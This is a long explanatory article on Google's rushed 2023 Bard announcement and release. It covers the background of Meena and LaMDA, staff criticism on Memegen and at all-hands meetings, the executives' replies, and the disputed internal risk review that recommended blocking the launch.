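# Google staff criticism of the 2023 Bard launch and how the company's leaders responded

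## Why Google held its chatbot back, and what changed after ChatGPT

In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and published an advertisement in which Bard gave a wrong answer. Employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" on an internal forum, and in April the press reported that Google had opened Bard to the public in March over the objections of staff who thought it wasn't ready. Because Google has since recovered, people still argue about whether its haste was a mistake or was necessary to catch up. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI as the company now "defending its turf", and according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026), Google counts 900 million regular users of Gemini, its name for Bard since 2024.

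Employees complained that Google had handled Bard's announcement badly and that the product was not fit to release. For several years before that, Google had a capable chatbot but chose not to release it to the public.

### Language models and their errors

A chatbot such as Bard or ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. To answer a question, the program predicts a token, which is a word or part of one, adds it to the text so far, and repeats this until the reply is complete. No step in this procedure checks whether the reply is true. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the Google model that later ran the first version of Bard, gives the example of a model that receives the opening sentences of a news article. The model will continue in a brisk journalistic style, because news articles are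 written that way, but without any link to a trustworthy source.

Researchers call the false statements that result "hallucinations". *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2026 paper, describes the common failure as plausible language with too little grounding in "the input, retrieved evidence, or relevant knowledge".

Bad training data are only part of the cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that ordinary training leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof relates how often a model generates errors to how often it misjudges whether a statement is valid. The model is tested on a set of statements, half valid and half false, and the probability it assigns to each one is treated as its verdict. Apart from some correction terms that are usually small, the model generates errors at least twice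 as often as it misjudges statements. Misjudgments are rare where facts follow a pattern, as in spelling. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen a person's birthday once or never has little basis for picking the right date out of 365. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model can be expected to give false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays.

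Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues published this analysis more than two years after Bard's release. Google knew well before then that models had trouble keeping to facts. Its *LaMDA* announcement in May 2021 described this as "something language models often struggle with".

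### Meena and LaMDA

LaMDA's predecessor, Meena, began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes training Meena on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Crowd workers then judged whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79 percent across the two questions, compared with 86 percent for people and 56 percent for the best of the older chatbots. The workers relied on common sense and did not look anything up, so the test measured conversational ability more than factual accuracy. In a blog post on the same work, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) left factuality to later research and wrote that Google was withholding a demonstration for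 the time being because of the challenges of safety and bias.

The fullest account of what happened inside the company is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023 that Fox Business carried. The Meena team wanted at least a limited release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, told the Journal that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Pichai had announced those principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Some staff were also thinking of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler. A Google spokesman said only that Meena had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases "for various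 reasons".

Noam Shazeer joined De Freitas, and the team renamed the project LaMDA. Shazeer was one of the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The model grew to 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about fifty times as many as Meena had, and the training text grew to 1.56 trillion words. The larger size improved conversation but did much less for safety and accuracy, so Thoppilan and colleagues added a checking stage. The model drafts a reply, sends queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and then revises the draft using the results. In one conversation, the model drafted a reply saying that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. The search found nothing to support this, and the final reply instead mentioned her training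 in Japanese flower arrangement, with a link.

With this stage in place, crowd workers could find a known source for 73.2 percent of the replies that made claims about the world. More than a quarter of such replies therefore failed a check that a search company would presumably want its product to pass, though an untraceable claim may still be true and the test covered only 784 turns of dialogue. Thoppilan and colleagues called their work a recipe for eventually making "production-ready versions".

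According to the Journal, De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, build it into the company's voice helper, Google Assistant, and offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, and 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* (2023) argued that it suited Assistant better than search, where people expect more accuracy. Executives did not offer a public demonstration. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay, without promising a release, and they left in late 2021 to found their own chatbot company, Character.

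Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient, told the Journal that Google again considered releasing a version of it at its May 2022 conference, but dropped the idea when his claim began to cause controversy internally. Google fired him that year, saying that his concerns lacked merit and that he had broken its confidentiality rules. In August 2022 it let the public try LaMDA, but only in three structured demonstrations in an app called AI Test Kitchen.

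It is hard to tell how much of this caution was principled and how much was commercial. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared for Google's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion that its parent company, Alphabet, earned in revenue in 2022. Google itself said that a research prototype is a long way from a product that people can safely use every day. The groundedness figures support that explanation, but they don't show which consideration mattered more to the people who decided. In November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that Google should not yet let people produce material in bulk without controls. He did not think it "would be responsible for us to be the people driving that", he said in the interview, which O'Brien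 (2023) used in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*.

### The researchers who left

Google was cautious about releasing its models, but several of its researchers say it did not welcome criticism of them. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-lead of the ethical AI team, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with the linguist Emily Bender and others. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), they warned of the models' energy use, of training data too vast for anyone to audit, and of text fluent enough to fool people. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, objected in an email to staff that they had given reviewers a day's notice instead of two weeks and had ignored recent work on efficiency and bias. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google had accepted her resignation. In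 an email that Platformer published alongside Dean's in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Gebru wrote that managers had ordered her to retract the paper without telling her who had objected to it or why. She says that Google then fired her for complaining to colleagues. A reply from a manager, Megan Kacholia, quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, partly supports both versions. Kacholia accepted the resignation but brought the end date forward because of that complaint. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and a co-author of the paper, in February 2021. The company said that she had copied confidential documents out of its systems; Mitchell said that she had been raising concerns about discrimination and about Gebru's treatment. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a part-time Google researcher, told The New York Times in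 2023 that reviewers had demanded substantial changes to his paper on the security and privacy risks of the largest models. He published it through his university instead and later resigned, citing "research censorship" among his reasons.

### The all-hands meeting of December 2022

Google employees have unusually direct ways to tell leaders they are unhappy with a decision. At all-hands meetings, executives answer questions from staff, many of them submitted through Dory, an internal tool that lets employees vote on one another's questions. Employees also post and vote on memes about the company on an internal site called Memegen. The votes indicate what the more vocal employees think, but they aren't a reliable measure of opinion across such a large workforce.

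At an all-hands meeting in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, staff asked why Google had fallen behind. CNBC reported that one question was whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity", since Google had had LaMDA for some time. Pichai and Dean answered that Google had more to lose than a start-up. They argued that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in Google's other products, especially search, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, which summarised CNBC's report. Dean said that Google wanted to put language models into prominent products, but that it was "super important we get this right". He joked that a chatbot unsure of its facts might tell you that elephants lay the largest eggs, a remark that 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* also took from CNBC. Pichai said that Google had to be "bold and responsible" and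 promised a turning point in 2023.

Dean's worries about bias, toxicity and made-up facts overlapped with those in the paper he had refused to approve two years before. Staff were asking Google to move faster, and two months later employees complained that it had rushed. There is no way to tell whether the same people made both complaints. The complaints don't conflict, since an employee could want Google to compete with ChatGPT and still object to a careless announcement or a chatbot that gave bad answers.

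### The code red and the hundred days

Later that month The New York Times reported that Google's leaders had declared a "code red". *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) reported that one executive called the response to ChatGPT "make or break" for the company. Pichai had overturned existing priorities, and Google had told its research teams and its trust and safety teams to work on new prototypes and products before a conference in May. *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (SiliconANGLE, 2022), citing the Times, said Google might show early tools to a limited number of users under lower trust and safety standards, with a warning that the output could be false or offensive. By March the company had shortened its safety reviews.

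Pichai later disputed the label, telling the Times podcast *Hard Fork* in spring 2023, "I did not issue a code red" (interview summarised in Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search*). He acknowledged that other people had probably sent emails using the phrase, and he confirmed that he was urging teams to move quickly. In public, meanwhile, executives kept stressing the dangers. James Manyika, a senior vice president, told a conference in December 2022 that there was "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges", as Curry (2022) reported in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*.

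In December, Google gave Sissie Hsiao, a vice president who ran Google Assistant, a hundred days to build a rival to ChatGPT, WIRED reported in 2025 after interviewing Hsiao and more than fifty other current and former employees. Quartz highlighted Hsiao's description of the order: "quality over speed, but fast". According to WIRED, Hsiao assembled about a hundred people from teams across the company, and their managers had no say. Depending on the day in December when the order was given, the deadline fell between 11 March and 10 April. Google released Bard on 21 March, within that range, but had announced it on 6 February, at least a month before the deadline.

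On 20 January 2023, Pichai told employees by email that Alphabet would lay off about 12,000 people, roughly 6 percent of its workforce. He took responsibility for hiring too many people during the boom of the previous two years, and wrote of the opportunity AI offered the company. He announced Bard seventeen days later, and the layoffs soon became a subject of memes.

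## The February announcement, the staff reaction and the executives' answers

### Three days of announcements

Pichai announced Bard on Monday, 6 February 2023, in a Google blog post titled *An important next step on our AI journey*. He wrote that Google was opening the chatbot to "trusted testers" and would make it more widely available to the public "in the coming weeks". This first version ran on a "lightweight" LaMDA, which was much smaller than the full model and needed less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback. Fortune (2023) called the announcement a "test launch".

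Pichai suggested using Bard to explain the discoveries of NASA's James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old, or to learn about the best current strikers in football. Later in the announcement, he wrote that Google was bringing its newest AI, including LaMDA, into its products, "starting with Search". He didn't mention Bard in that passage, though people already use search engines for both tasks.

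On Tuesday Microsoft showed reporters at its Redmond headquarters a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. A limited number of people could already try it. CNBC reported that Google had published its post to get ahead of this event. That is plausible, given Hsiao's later deadline, but ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* noted that nobody outside Google knew whether it had brought the date forward. Earlier reports had suggested May.

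On Wednesday Google streamed an event about search from Paris. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of search, said that generative AI could help with questions that have "no one right answer", such as which car to buy, according to Popular Science's *The highlights and lowlights from the Google AI event*. He showed only a few slides about Bard, and much of the event was about maps, image recognition and the arts. CNBC reported that viewers had expected more and that some employees hadn't known the event was happening. One presenter forgot to bring the phone needed for a demonstration. Google didn't explain how or when it would build Bard into its search engine. Microsoft had shown a chatbot working inside Bing the day before.

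### The telescope error

By then people had found a mistake in an advertisement Google had posted on Twitter. The short clip showed a user asking Bard which of the Webb telescope's new discoveries to tell a nine-year-old about. One of the answers credited the telescope with "the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system". In fact, the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope, in Chile, took the first such picture in 2004, and astronomers confirmed in 2005 that the object was a planet. The Webb telescope did not launch until 2021. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) pointed out that astronomers do use the Webb telescope to study planets around other stars, so the answer was close enough to the truth to sound right.

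Reuters reporters Coulter and Bensinger wrote in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that their agency was the first to point out the error, shortly before the Paris event. Reuters may have been the first news organisation to do so, but according to CMSWire, the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay had corrected the claim in a tweet the day before.

The mistake appeared in a clip that Google published, but many accounts place it in a live demonstration. Popular Science did so at first and corrected its article on 13 February. *In just one year, Google turns AI setbacks into dominance* (Urbain, 2025) still put it at a launch event in March 2023. The difference affects who was at fault, because Google couldn't have checked a chatbot's live answers in advance but could have caught this mistake with a quick search before publishing the clip.

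A Google spokesperson said that the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers. The spokesperson thus in effect admitted that Google had advertised Bard before that round of testing began, but did not explain who had approved the clip. Testing a chatbot is also different from checking an advertisement. The mistake is therefore good evidence that Google handled the announcement carelessly, but weaker evidence that Bard was unfit for release, because a single answer can't show how often the chatbot was wrong. Still, Google had presumably picked an answer that it thought would show Bard at its best.

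### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Press reports give different figures for the fall in Alphabet's share price that followed, mostly because they cover different periods. The shares fell 7.7 percent on Wednesday, 8 February, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023). That cut roughly $100 billion from the company's value of about $1.35 trillion. The 9 percent that Coulter and Bensinger reported was the lowest point of the day's trading, though CMSWire gave it as the fall by the close. On Thursday the shares dropped by as much as another 5.1 percent, taking the two-day loss to about $170 billion. CNBC's figure of more than 9 percent is for the week, and it is smaller than the two-day fall at its worst, so the shares must have gained some ground at other points in the week.

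Investors were reacting to more than the telescope error, and nobody can say how much of the $100 billion loss that error caused. Coulter and Bensinger also blamed the dull Paris event and the fear that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, whose shares rose about 3 percent on Wednesday. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told them that Google had been "scrambling" to catch up in search and had rushed the announcement as a result. King Lip of Baker Avenue Wealth Management, which held shares in both companies, thought the worries about Alphabet might be overblown.

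### The posts on Memegen

On 10 February, CNBC published some of the posts that employees had shared on Memegen. In several, employees complained that Google had rushed. One post had the caption "Rushing Bard to market in a panic validated the market's fear about us" above a picture of a bird with its face in its wing.

Other employees accused Google's leaders of short-term thinking. One wrote, "Dear Sundar, the Bard launch and the layoffs were rushed, botched, and myopic", and asked Pichai to return to "a long-term outlook". Another proposed giving Pichai and the rest of the leadership a "Perf NI", the lowest rating in the company's performance reviews. The employee called them "comically short sighted" and "un-Googlely" in their pursuit of "sharpening focus", a dig at Pichai, who had told staff the year before to be more focused. Google's managers often urge employees to be "Googley", which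 loosely means ambitious, hardworking, respectful and good at working in a team.

An employee's meme about the share price referred to the layoffs three weeks earlier. The employee wrote over a photograph of Nicolas Cage smiling that firing 12,000 people raised the stock by 3 percent while "one rushed AI presentation drops it by 8%". Another image, which didn't mention Bard, showed a burning dumpster with Google's logo and the caption "How everything's felt since last year".

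In the posts that CNBC quoted, employees criticised the announcement and did not complain about the quality of Bard's answers. Most had probably never used the chatbot, since Google did not start testing it across the company until the following week.

The posts show that some employees were blaming Pichai by name where their colleagues could see it, but not how many of Google's employees agreed. CNBC found the tone more serious than Memegen's usual jokes. It described some posts as highly rated and wrote that one had received many upvotes, but it gave no numbers and didn't explain how it had obtained the posts or chosen which to quote. Employees who thought the announcement had gone well, or didn't care, had less reason to post. An upvote for a meme about both Bard and the layoffs could also have come from someone angry about only one of them.

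### Interviews, a testing drive and more jokes

Google's leaders first responded publicly by discussing the technology's limits. Raghavan told the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag that a chatbot could produce "a convincing but completely made-up answer", according to NDTV's *Google Search Head Warns Against "Hallucinating" AI Chatbots* (2023). He said Google felt the urgency but didn't want to mislead the public.

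On 13 February, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, went further at a conference in Mountain View, saying Google had hesitated to turn the technology into a product "because it didn't think it was really ready" (quoted by Tan in *Google didn't think its Bard AI was 'really ready' for a product*). *‘Salad shooter’* (2023), SiliconANGLE's report from the conference, also quotes him as saying that "you don't want to put a system out that either says wrong things" or toxic ones.

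Hennessy was explaining why Google had been slow, so his remark isn't quite an admission that the company had announced Bard too early. ITPro took him to mean that Google had thought Bard too immature to demonstrate in public, but he praised the technology as a "demonstration vehicle". The conference's host, Celesta Capital, published a transcript, *Tech Trend Outlook* (2023), in which he describes chatbots in general as not "yet productized". He declined to comment on the public's reaction to Bard. But he chaired the board of a company that had promised a week earlier to open Bard to the public within weeks, and he gave no sign that the problems he described had been resolved.

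Google began "dogfooding" Bard, or having its own employees use it before the public did, on 14 February. Business Insider reported that Pichai emailed the whole company the next day to ask everyone for two to four hours of testing that week. He wrote that thousands of people inside and outside Google were already testing the chatbot's answers. He called the moment "uncomfortably exciting" and said that the most important thing was to build a great product and develop it responsibly. CMSWire quoted more of the memo, including a reminder that some of Google's most successful products "were not first to market". The memo was close to what the critics on Memegen had been asking for, but the published extracts contain no apology for the announcement or account of what had gone wrong with it.

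Raghavan then told employees to ask Bard about subjects they understood well and rewrite any wrong answers, because the chatbot "learns best by example", according to 9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers*. Developers can train a language model further on these questions and corrected answers to make it more likely to produce similar answers. The rewritten answers had to be polite, neutral and in the first person, and could not imply that Bard had emotions or human experiences. If Bard gave legal, medical or financial advice, or said something hateful, employees were to mark the answer with a thumbs down instead of rewriting it, according to Goodwin's *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot*. Participants would get a badge for their internal profiles, and the ten most active people in Raghavan's organisation could give him their feedback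 in person.

This was a sensible way to find and correct bad answers, but Google asked its employees to do it nine days after announcing the chatbot. Raghavan wrote that the technology was "still in its early days".

Some employees used the testing to make fun of the request. Maxwell and Langley (2023), in *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs*, describe one who asked Bard to imagine an IT company that had laid off 12,000 people and whose chief executive then sent staff "a cheerful email" asking them to play with a chatbot. Asked whether that was appropriate, Bard replied that it was not. Asked whether Google should fire people by email without a thank you or a goodbye, it replied that this would be "a very impersonal way to let someone go". Another employee asked for a joke about the layoffs, and Bard answered that it was afraid it wouldn't have a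 job tomorrow. A language model tends to follow the slant of a question, so these replies reveal little about Bard, but the exchanges suggest that some staff resented being given extra work so soon after the layoffs.

### The all-hands meeting of 2 March

Employees questioned the executives on 2 March, at the first companywide meeting since the Bard announcement. Most of the top-rated questions on Dory were about Google's priorities for Bard. CNBC obtained audio of the meeting, and *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting…* (Elias, 2023) is the fullest account of it. The US Justice Department later used the article as an exhibit in its antitrust case against Google. The exhibit reproduces the whole article but isn't a transcript of the meeting, so Elias's selection of quotations is still the main evidence for what people said.

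In one comment, which someone read aloud, an employee called the first public demonstration "demoralizing" and said it had sent the stock "into a nosedive". The employee asked, "What really happened?" and requested "candid thoughts on what went wrong at the Bard launch".

Pichai passed the question to Jack Krawczyk, the product lead for Bard, who was speaking at an all-hands meeting for the first time. Krawczyk said that such questions "can be fair" but that "Bard has not launched" and Google had only told the world it was testing something. He mentioned the excitement in the industry and Microsoft's event that week, and said Google's own event had really been about search. He added that there could be "challenges around the external perception".

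Krawczyk was right that Bard hadn't launched, if launching means opening a product to the public. Only testers could use it, and Pichai had written in his 15 February memo about getting it "ready for launch". But staff had reason to use the word. Pichai had written in his blog post that "we're releasing it initially" with the smaller model, and the press had called it a launch from the first day. More importantly, the employee was asking about a public demonstration, which had taken place and which Google could have botched whether or not anyone could use the chatbot. Krawczyk's distinction matters to the question of whether Bard was fit for release, because on 2 March Google still had time to improve it or to wait.

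Pichai then gave the only explanation of the timing. He said that once Google had decided to give Bard to outside testers, "things could leak and it was important we positioned it". That is a reasonable motive for publishing a blog post, but it doesn't explain why the advertisement contained an error or why the Paris event offered so little. Neither man is reported to have explained those problems. Elias wrote that Krawczyk "danced around the subject", which seems fair.

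Another top-rated comment read, "Launching AI seems like a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy." Pichai laughed and said he disagreed with the premise. He said Google had worked on AI for a long time and spent more on AI research and development than any other company, but he granted that it had to stay focused on users and build things that made a difference to them. His reply showed that the technology wasn't a knee-jerk reaction, as Meena and LaMDA had already made clear, but the employee was criticizing the decision to launch. Google had held its chatbots back for years and then rearranged its priorities within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so Pichai's point about research spending didn't adequately answer the charge of haste. On strategy, he said he hoped to give more details after the company's developer conference, which did not yet have a date.

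An employee also asked why Google had lost so many of the people named on a paper about a prominent AI architecture, almost certainly the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. Jeff Dean answered that the field was "super-competitive" and that people with these skills were in high demand. He said Google had two of the best AI research teams in the world, and that its researchers could both publish papers and work on products with millions of users. Pichai added that some of the world's best researchers and engineers had recently been talking to Google about joining. The two executives explained the demand for Google's researchers, but not why the researchers had chosen to leave. Dean could have given a more specific answer in at least one case, since Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, had left after failing to persuade Google to show its chatbot to the public.

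"Bard and ChatGPT are large language models, not knowledge models", one employee wrote. The employee said they were great at producing text that sounded human but bad at making sure it was true, and asked why their first big application should be search, "which at its heart is about finding true information".

"I just want to be very clear: Bard is not search," Krawczyk replied. He called it an experiment and a "creative companion" that could spark the imagination, and said Google already had a product for anything closer to search. But he conceded that Google couldn't stop people from using Bard like search, and said the company had built an internal feature called "Search It" for those who did. Google would also try to show users how confident it was in an answer, and a tab offering other drafts would make the results look less like search results.

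Krawczyk's claim is consistent with the wording of the February post, in which Pichai described Bard and the coming AI features in search separately. It fits less well with Google's other statements and actions, which gave employees reason to think Bard was meant for search. Pichai had written that Bard drew on the web for "fresh, high-quality responses", the advertisement had shown a user asking it for facts, and Raghavan had presented it at an event about search. CNBC had also reported that Google was testing designs for its search page with Bard built in.

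Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of engineering for search, agreed that Bard was "really separate from search" and came closer to addressing the question. She said Google had a long history of using language models in search, including BERT and MUM, and wanted to "keep the heart of what search is" while it experimented. But Google had used BERT mainly to interpret queries and web pages, and users still got links to pages that other people had written. The employee worried about a model writing the answer itself. None of the executives disputed that such answers could be false, and none explained why search was still the right place to start.

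Another employee asked Pichai for uses of Bard other than search, pointing out that Google had told staff to help with search and to rewrite answers with factual information. Pichai stressed that Bard was experimental and had limitations, and said that products like it improve as more people use them, in "a virtuous cycle". Elias does not report him naming a specific use. Several employees told her that the executives' inconsistent statements had left people more confused.

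## The internal risk review and the public release in March 2023

Google opened Bard to the public nineteen days after Jack Krawczyk told employees that it had not launched. That month, two employees whose job was to review AI products had recommended blocking the release. Most of what outsiders know about their advice comes from two articles published in April 2023. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report that Communications Today carried, draws on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of the two companies. The Times did not say how many of the 15 had worked at Google. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, a Bloomberg report (Love and Alba, 2023), draws on internal documents and 18 current and former Google workers. Some people may have talked to both news organisations, so the articles don't necessarily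 confirm each other.

### How Google reviewed its AI products

Jen Gennai led the responsible innovation group, which checked Google's products against its AI principles. Before ChatGPT, a review could involve months of testing by about a dozen people. According to Google's 2022 blog post *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a product team "can request" a review before a launch. Reviewers rated the risk of harm and worked with the team to reduce it. They could then approve the product, approve it with conditions or refuse approval. If a new application might affect several product areas, the decision went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior leaders from research, product and business.

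According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), reviewers estimated a risk by multiplying the size of the possible harm by its likelihood and frequency. They also considered the harm of not launching, for example if a medical tool could help doctors with a diagnosis. Most products got approval as long as the team adopted the reviewers' suggestions. But after a review, Google withheld its image generator, Imagen, partly because it tended to depict people with lighter skin. LaMDA, the model behind Bard, had gone through eleven reviews by then.

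Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except at Google Cloud and in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Google's own phrase, "can request", is consistent with this. A team in a hurry could apparently have skipped the review, so it counts in Google's favour that the group evaluated Bard at all.

### The push for faster approval

After ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the Advanced Technology Review Council and told its members that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Gennai, who attended, described the meeting to her staff in a recording that the Times reviewed. By her account, Walker told the executives, "This is the company priority", asked what their concerns were and added, "Let's get in line." He told them to fast-track AI projects, though some executives said they would maintain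 safety standards. Gennai was recalling Walker's words, so his exact wording is uncertain, but her staff learned from her that the executives who decided difficult cases were under pressure to hurry.

In December, Gennai suggested at a meeting of her group that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster, Bloomberg reported. Google scored its products in several categories to measure whether they were ready for the public, and each category had a minimum score for release. The minimum for child safety stayed at 100 percent. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said a product might not have to reach 99 percent: "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something".

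Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the scores. The most natural reading is that a score is the share of test cases a product passes, so a threshold of 99 percent allows one failure in a hundred and a threshold of 80 to 85 percent allows 15 to 20. Even then, a score of 80 wouldn't mean that a fifth of the answers users saw were biased, because testers often choose questions likely to make a model fail. Fairness scores also don't measure accuracy, so a chatbot could pass every test for bias and still give a pilot dangerous advice. Neither article gives a threshold for accuracy or the scores Bard received, so it isn't clear that Google ever used the lower fairness threshold for Bard.

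A January 2023 Times article, which Khaleej Times carried, described an internal presentation about a fast-track review process called the "Green Lane". Google was pushing the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products faster. It also planned to have development teams conduct their own reviews and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

Google wrote new standards while it sped up its reviews. Early in 2023 it shared a list of about 20 policy priorities for Bard, which the responsible innovation group had developed with the Responsible AI team. One employee called the priorities "reasonably clear and relatively robust" in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post report from May 2023. Other employees had little faith in the scores and thought the exercise was largely for show. They wanted Google to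 disclose what was in the training data or let outside experts examine the model.

### What employees wrote after testing Bard

In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong, according to Bloomberg. Its reporters also saw screenshots of comments from employees who had tested Bard before the release. One called it "a pathological liar" and another "cringe-worthy". One employee wrote that Bard, when asked how to land a plane, regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another wrote that its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

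Unlike the earlier Memegen posts, which criticised the announcement, these comments criticised the product, and most came from people who had used it. They don't show how often Bard was wrong, since Google had asked staff to find and rewrite bad answers and Bloomberg presumably quoted the most striking remarks. In a memo that Newsio (2023) reprinted with CNBC's report on it, Pichai wrote that 80,000 employees had helped to test Bard by the release. Fewer than a tenth as many had read the February note, and not all of them agreed with it. Still, the comments describe a serious problem. Few people will ever use a chatbot to help land a plane, but many might ask one about diving, and a beginner would have trouble recognising a dangerous answer.

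### The accounts of the March risk evaluation

The Times reported that Gennai's group had already documented concerns that chatbots could give people false information, harm those who formed an emotional bond with them, and help people carry out mass harassment online. Two of the group's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation of Bard in March. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that the reviewers recommended blocking the release because they believed Bard wasn't ready, despite its safeguards. The same people said that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and downplayed the severity of the risks. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that she overruled an evaluation's conclusion that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm.

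Gennai told the Times that reviewers weren't meant to advise for or against releasing Bard because it was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't solely hers, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. She said those leaders found it "appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch" with continued training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. In 2025 Google told WIRED that no team with a role in approving or blocking a launch had advised against releasing Bard.

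These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In her published replies, Gennai didn't deny that the reviewers had advised against the release or that she had removed that advice. Her explanation that they weren't supposed to give such advice suggests that they did. She could also have overruled the two reviewers, as Bloomberg put it, and still left the final decision to people above her. Google's statement to WIRED could also be true, however strongly the reviewers objected, if they had no formal role in approving or blocking the launch.

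The main disagreement is over how Gennai changed the list of risks. She said she corrected mistakes and added risks, while the Times's sources said she made the risks look less severe. She could have added risks and also lowered some of the ratings, and the reviewers might have seen her corrections as attempts to play down the danger. Comparing the document before and after her edits could settle this, but neither the Times nor Bloomberg published either version.

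It is also unclear whether the reviewers had a formal say. Google's 2022 blog post lists "non-approval" as a possible result of a review. In Google's undated one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, reviewers "decide whether to pursue or not pursue" an application. But in both documents, senior executives decide cases that affect several products, and the 2022 progress update describes the reviewers' work more modestly as "launch guidance". The leaders Gennai described sound very much like the Advanced Technology Review Council, so it may have been normal for them to make the decision.

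But neither the blog post nor the one-page summary mentions a rule barring reviewers from recommending against an experiment's release. Google may have introduced one after the code red. According to the Post, Google had relaxed its standards for releasing experimental AI tools to smaller groups and developed new measures for evaluating them. If the rule was new, the two reviewers may not have known about it when they wrote their recommendation.

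It matters more whether the senior leaders knew what the reviewers had recommended. If they read only Gennai's version, they may have approved the release without knowing that two reviewers wanted to stop it. They could have found out another way, and they might have gone ahead regardless. But the reviewers' opinion that Bard wasn't ready would have been useful to the people with the power to block it, even if the reviewers had no such power themselves.

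### The release on 21 March

People in the United States and the United Kingdom could join a waitlist for Bard from 21 March. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) called it "an early experiment". Bard ran on the lightweight version of LaMDA, although employees had begun testing a larger model, "Big Bard", in mid-March, according to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*. A disclaimer warned users that Bard "may display inaccurate or offensive information that doesn't represent Google's views".

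Users could choose among several drafts of an answer and click "Google it" to check it with a search. Google also capped the number of exchanges in each conversation. It later explained in *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI* that the cap was meant to ensure quality and accuracy and discourage people from treating the chatbot as a person.

Hsiao and Collins included one of Bard's mistakes in their post to show people what to expect. When suggesting easy indoor plants, Bard had given the wrong scientific name for the ZZ plant, which the two executives corrected. Six weeks earlier, Google had published an advertisement for Bard without noticing an error in it.

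Pichai gave a similar warning in his memo to employees that day. "Things will go wrong," he wrote, but he called user feedback "critical to improving the product and the underlying technology". He thanked the employees who had tested Bard and said they should be proud of the work. He wrote that Google had taken a responsible approach and had invited 10,000 trusted testers from a variety of backgrounds. He didn't mention the reviewers' objections. Newsio reported that Alphabet's shares were up almost 4 percent in midday trading.

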